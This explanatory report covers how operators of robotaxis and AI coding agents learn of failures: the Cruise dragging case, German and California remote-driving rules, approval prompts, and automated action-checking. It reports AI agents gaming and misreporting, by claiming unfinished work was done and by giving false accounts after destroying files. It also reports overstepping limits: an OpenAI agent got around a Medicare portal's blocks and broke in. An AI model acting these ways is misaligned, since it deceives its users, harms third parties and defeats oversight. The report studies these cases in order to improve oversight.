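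According to a recall document published by NHTSA, Cruise's cars either pulled out of traffic or stayed still after a collision, depending partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have stayed put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but dangerous when a pedestrian is on the ground in front of the car.

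The car's sensors picked up evidence that its label was wrong. The Autopian, a car news site, reports that at least one camera and the lidar picked up the woman's legs. The software did not identify them as legs or treat them as a reason to stay still.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. The firm's report, as The Autopian quotes it, relies on a Cruise interviewer's notes from talking to two remote assistance operators. One said they had seen the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, and that "You could see and hear the bumps." The other saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side." So the link carried picture and sound, and at least one operator was watching before the car finished moving. The notes don't show exactly what each operator could see at each moment, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation couldn't determine this either.

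A better alert would probably not have stopped the dragging. If the car averaged 5 mph, it covered the 20 feet in under three seconds, and people need far longer to make sense of a traffic scene. The car began to pull over almost at once, before remote staff could assess what had happened. They would have had time only if a rule had kept the car still until somebody had checked.

The operators seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team worked it out for itself early the next morning. According to the programmer Dan Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, California's motor vehicle department later claimed that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging and had shown only part of the video. Operators need a way to alert the people in charge, even when the car's own report describes something milder.

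Bryant Walker Smith pointed out for Stanford CIS that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. That is a reason to be careful with the report's account of who knew what and when. It matters less for the engineering, since Cruise admitted in the recall that its software could choose the wrong response.

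### Checks that don't share the fault

In Austin, a Waymo car acted on wrong information from an operator, but at Cruise the error came from the car's own software. Any alert that depended on the collision detector would have wrongly reported a side impact, and if the detector had missed the collision, there might have been no alert. A faulty component may cause a wrong alert or none at all, and clearer wording or a stronger vibration won't correct that.

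One remedy is to send evidence along with the software's label. A collision alert could include the sound, the measured jolt and several seconds of video from every side of the car, so that the operator can judge whether the label is right. The car should also stay still after any contact with a person until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. This will sometimes block a road unnecessarily, but that does far less harm than injuring the person again.

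A separate sensor can test the label. For example, a camera or pressure strip under the car could detect a person there without relying on the software that classifies collisions. Existing measurements can also help. If the motors are working unusually hard for the car's speed, something may be holding it back, whatever the collision detector reports.

A status check should measure what happened rather than what the system ordered. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the unlit light to mean that it had closed. Likewise, if a robotaxi reports "doors closed" only because it has sent the command to close them, the operator can't tell from the report whether they actually closed.

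People easily overestimate how independent two systems are. Two programs that analyse images from the same camera will both fail when mud covers the lens, and two sensors that share a power supply can fail together. A separate monitor works best if it is simple enough to test thoroughly and can do little except stop the car safely.

A self-check can also be wrong. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash involving a test car from Pony.ai, a robotaxi company. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. A monitor that finds a problem should trigger a controlled stop, because the shutdown in this case was more dangerous than the supposed fault.

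### Rules in Germany, California and Britain

Germany's rules are the most specific of the three. The transport ministry's ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. It allows people to drive vehicles remotely on public roads in approved areas, at up to 80 km/h. The driver must be in Germany and may drive only one vehicle at a time.

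The picture delay and the command delay together may not exceed 200 milliseconds unless the company takes extra measures. Above that limit, a visual, audible or haptic signal must alert the driver, and the system must calculate and show a lower speed:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h has to slow to 33 km/h so that it covers 2.8 metres during the delay, the same distance as at 50 km/h with a 200-millisecond delay. If the delay is still too long when the car reaches the new speed, the system recalculates from that speed. If the delay stayed at 300 milliseconds, the car would slow to 22 km/h, then 15, and eventually almost to a stop.

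The limit is consistent with the robot study, in which people's control first became measurably worse at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The limit leaves less margin if people lose control as abruptly as the simulated lane-keeping program did.

| Subject | What the German ordinance requires |
|---|---|
| Constant display | Stopping distance, including the distance covered during the delay; the car's lane and path; the current delay |
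| View ahead | At least 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high for cars and light vans |
| Sound | Surrounding sounds with a sense of direction, no later than the picture, and no off switch |
| Touch | Controls that help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance |
| Lost link | The vehicle detects the loss and stops by itself in as safe a place as possible, with its hazard lights on |
| Restart | Only after someone has found and removed the cause |

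Companies can show the delay by drawing the car's estimated position or path on the video, which is a simple predictive display. The ordinance also requires the emergency braking system to be functionally separate from the system that stops the car when the link fails. The car must stop if the driver leaves the desk, but if the driver seems inattentive, a warning comes first.

The ordinance expires at the end of November 2030. Until then, companies must commission independent research into how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers themselves. The final report is due three years after a vehicle is registered.

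California's new rules, dated 28 April 2026, focus more on what remote staff must be able to do. Both remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop. Companies must describe how the car reaches a "minimal risk condition", which a California DMV draft of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The Assembly's overview doesn't mention a maximum delay or required displays. Unlike Germany, California lets remote drivers work from abroad.

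California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for cars in public service, defines a data recorder that stores the state of the car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. A recorder built only to that definition would not have recorded the dragging in the Cruise case, because it happened after the impact.

Britain is still writing its rules for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a framework, but the law firm SHMA (2026) noted in February that almost all of the Act's provisions depended on further legislation. The Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*, which closed in March, contained 125 questions for the industry and the public. In June the government began another consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles it will use to decide which self-driving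 vehicles may use public roads. Under the Act, a vehicle is not self-driving if a person is controlling it or watching it in order to intervene immediately, so those principles will not by themselves cover someone who steers a car from a desk.

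## How are people alerted to what software agents do?

A software agent makes no sound or movement as it works, so operators learn what it is doing from text on a screen, much of which the agent writes itself. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write code, run commands and change files on a developer's computer. One wrong command can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger.

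Four kinds of signal take the place of physical cues.

| Signal | When it reaches the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt: the agent asks permission to act | Before the action | People approve without reading |
| Progress display: running text, a plan or a list of finished steps | During the work, if the operator is watching | The agent may report work it has not done |
| Notification: a message that the agent has finished or is waiting | When the agent stops | Gives little detail about what the agent did |
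| Log: a record of the agent's actions | Afterwards, if somebody opens it | Few people read it |

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but only 20 per cent logged or audited its actions. Forty-one per cent said agents often reported that work was finished when parts of it were missing or broken.

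Some companies vary the signal according to the risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe how Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, asks the user for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user watches, and it refuses some tasks.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission before running most commands. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

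The testers did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
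|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Using both would have blocked only six more than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Alarm fatigue explains only a small part of the failure to block commands, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. It may not explain the whole decline either. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

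Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and less reason to read carefully, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so it is hard to tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or were approving everything.

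Data from real users suggest that the type of request affects how people respond. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of single prompts. The low rate for prompts is partly to be expected, because most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. But a plan also makes the agent's intentions easier to judge. The developers in Wu's survey most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked (51 per cent), while only 34 per cent mentioned a risky command. The three more common problems are much easier to spot in a plan than in a single command.

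### Careful with code, less careful with actions

About half of the developers in the survey carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 61 per cent of these careful reviewers (64 of 105) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

An agent can do harm that doesn't show up in the code it writes. If it reads a file of passwords while fixing a bug, the finished code may look perfect. Of the seven types of action the survey asked about, developers were most likely to approve access to the internet or connected tools without close review, and 36 per cent often did so. They were least likely to do this for reading passwords or other sensitive files, but 21 per cent still often did.

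Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't aware of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more of these approvals for six of the seven types of action.

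These habits are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Approving without close review is also reasonable when an action can't do any damage. Encouragingly, developers who inspected diffs (lists of the exact lines changed) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

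### Prompts that hide the effect

Users who do read a prompt may still lack the information they need to decide. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information, and some reports involved both.

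The approval prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script sounds routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even simple jobs can produce requests that are hard to read. When the researchers asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a command that also checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, and searched for the word afterwards.

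The agents rarely alerted anyone after doing damage. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68 per cent carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11 per cent gave a false account. Most users (83 per cent) noticed the damage straight away, but this figure is probably too high because people can't report damage they never discover. Of the cases where the report showed whether the files could be recovered, 40 per cent involved permanent loss.

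Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user approves them. The user decides after seeing a list of the files the agent added, changed or deleted. While the agent works, YoloFS asks the user for permission only when the agent tries to use something outside the project, such as a secret key. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In eight of 11 tests with commands that secretly destroyed files, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, but the changes still needed the user's approval.

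The tests do not show whether a person would have caught those three, because a program simulated the user. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, whereas a real session could end with hundreds of changed files to review. Holding changes back does not work for an email or a payment, which takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to oversee the agent while doing their own work, and it produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than they can read them. Because most decisions are routine, people come to make them quickly and by habit, and they do not easily switch to careful thought when a dangerous request appears. Over time they also lose the skills and project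 knowledge they would need to spot a mistake, an example of what Bainbridge called an irony of automation.

Companies may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, this training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later mistakes harder to notice.

The approval data and older research on automation support the early steps of the argument well. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker for coding agents, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

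Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty remedies. Some add deliberate friction, such as having users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what their approval assumes. Others group related actions for review, or plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Employers could also require breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. The researchers do not test these remedies together on people supervising agents, and they warn that employers could misuse records of reviewers' attention to judge their performance.

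One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act and the user has to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. The paper agrees that they would help, but notes that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much.

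### The case for fewer requests

Anthropic also believes that constant prompts wear people down, but its solution is to have software handle most of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions go to a second model for approval. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations cannot influence its decision.

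The check makes a fast first pass that flags anything suspicious, then a slower second pass that rechecks whatever was flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, while the two together blocked only 0.4 per cent. However, adding the second pass also let through more actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Among 52 real actions of this kind, the share missed rose from about 7 to 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate for the two passes together could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

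False alarms create little work for the user in this design, because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic acknowledges that the filter is arguably less safe for someone who reads every prompt carefully. But many people had already stopped doing so. At some point, 62 per cent of users had bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. In a sample of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the harm and users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

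Despite their different conclusions, Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic both recommend automated checks and fewer trivial requests. Mitchell and colleagues want people to use the attention this saves for difficult decisions and for keeping their skills, whereas Anthropic emphasises that agents can now work unattended for hours. Someone who hears from an agent only after 20 blocked actions has the same problem as a robotaxi operator who joins a scene midway. The evidence supports filtering out routine commands, but the few requests that remain should show what the agent has been doing and what the action would change. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

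### When asking more often is less safe

Sending every action to a person seems like the cautious choice. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how it could let more danger through. Software gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

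reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also adds harmless requests that tire the reviewer. Beyond some point, this fatigue outweighs the benefit of reviewing more dangerous actions.

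| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share to send for review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions. The formula uses no human data and assumes that the reviewer never recovers, even after a break. The actions were deliberately difficult, and one person decided which counted as dangerous. Three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions.

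The assumption about fresh reviewers also looks far too generous. Turan assumes a reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and still catches 20 per cent when exhausted, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent early in their sessions. If real reviewers do that badly, they will miss more than four in five dangerous actions no matter how many requests they receive. Reducing the number of requests would then help less than making each one easier to judge.

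### Sound and touch for software agents

Anthropic, Wu's team and Zhong's team all studied requests and records on a screen. None of them tested sounds, vibrations or ambient displays, such as a lamp that changes colour when an agent needs help. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues describe do not include these signals either, so any advice on using them with software agents has to come from other settings.

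In the most relevant experiment, people doing another visual task followed a download better through quickening vibrations than through a progress bar. A developer reading a document could perhaps follow an agent's progress the same way. A short sound would suit an agent that has stopped and is waiting for an answer, since the developer might otherwise not notice for an hour. Neither signal would make a dangerous command easier to understand, and a buzz for every routine request would add another alarm for developers to ignore.

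A useful test would give developers other work while an agent runs. Some would be alerted by sounds or vibrations, and the rest only by on-screen messages. Researchers should measure how soon people notice that the agent needs them and how many planted errors they catch once they look. A signal that helped people notice sooner but not catch more errors might lead them to approve dangerous actions sooner.

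### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

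| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

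OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company started that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI therefore had records of the break-in, but nobody there seems to have acted on them at the time. Services Australia's systems missed it too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

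The first warning to Australia then went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours for a daily check. OpenAI had recorded the incident at least 29 days before the warning came.

The known harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen combined health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. But for 88 days after the break-in, the flaw still allowed anyone who found it to run instructions on a government server without a password.

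An alert in June could have shortened that period considerably. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had blocked the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks. Software could watch for that sequence and pause the agent until someone has checked what it did. Agents often retry after ordinary errors, so the software would need to distinguish reloading a broken page from trying to get past a refusal. OpenAI would also need a contact at the affected organisation who is on duty when the alert arrives.
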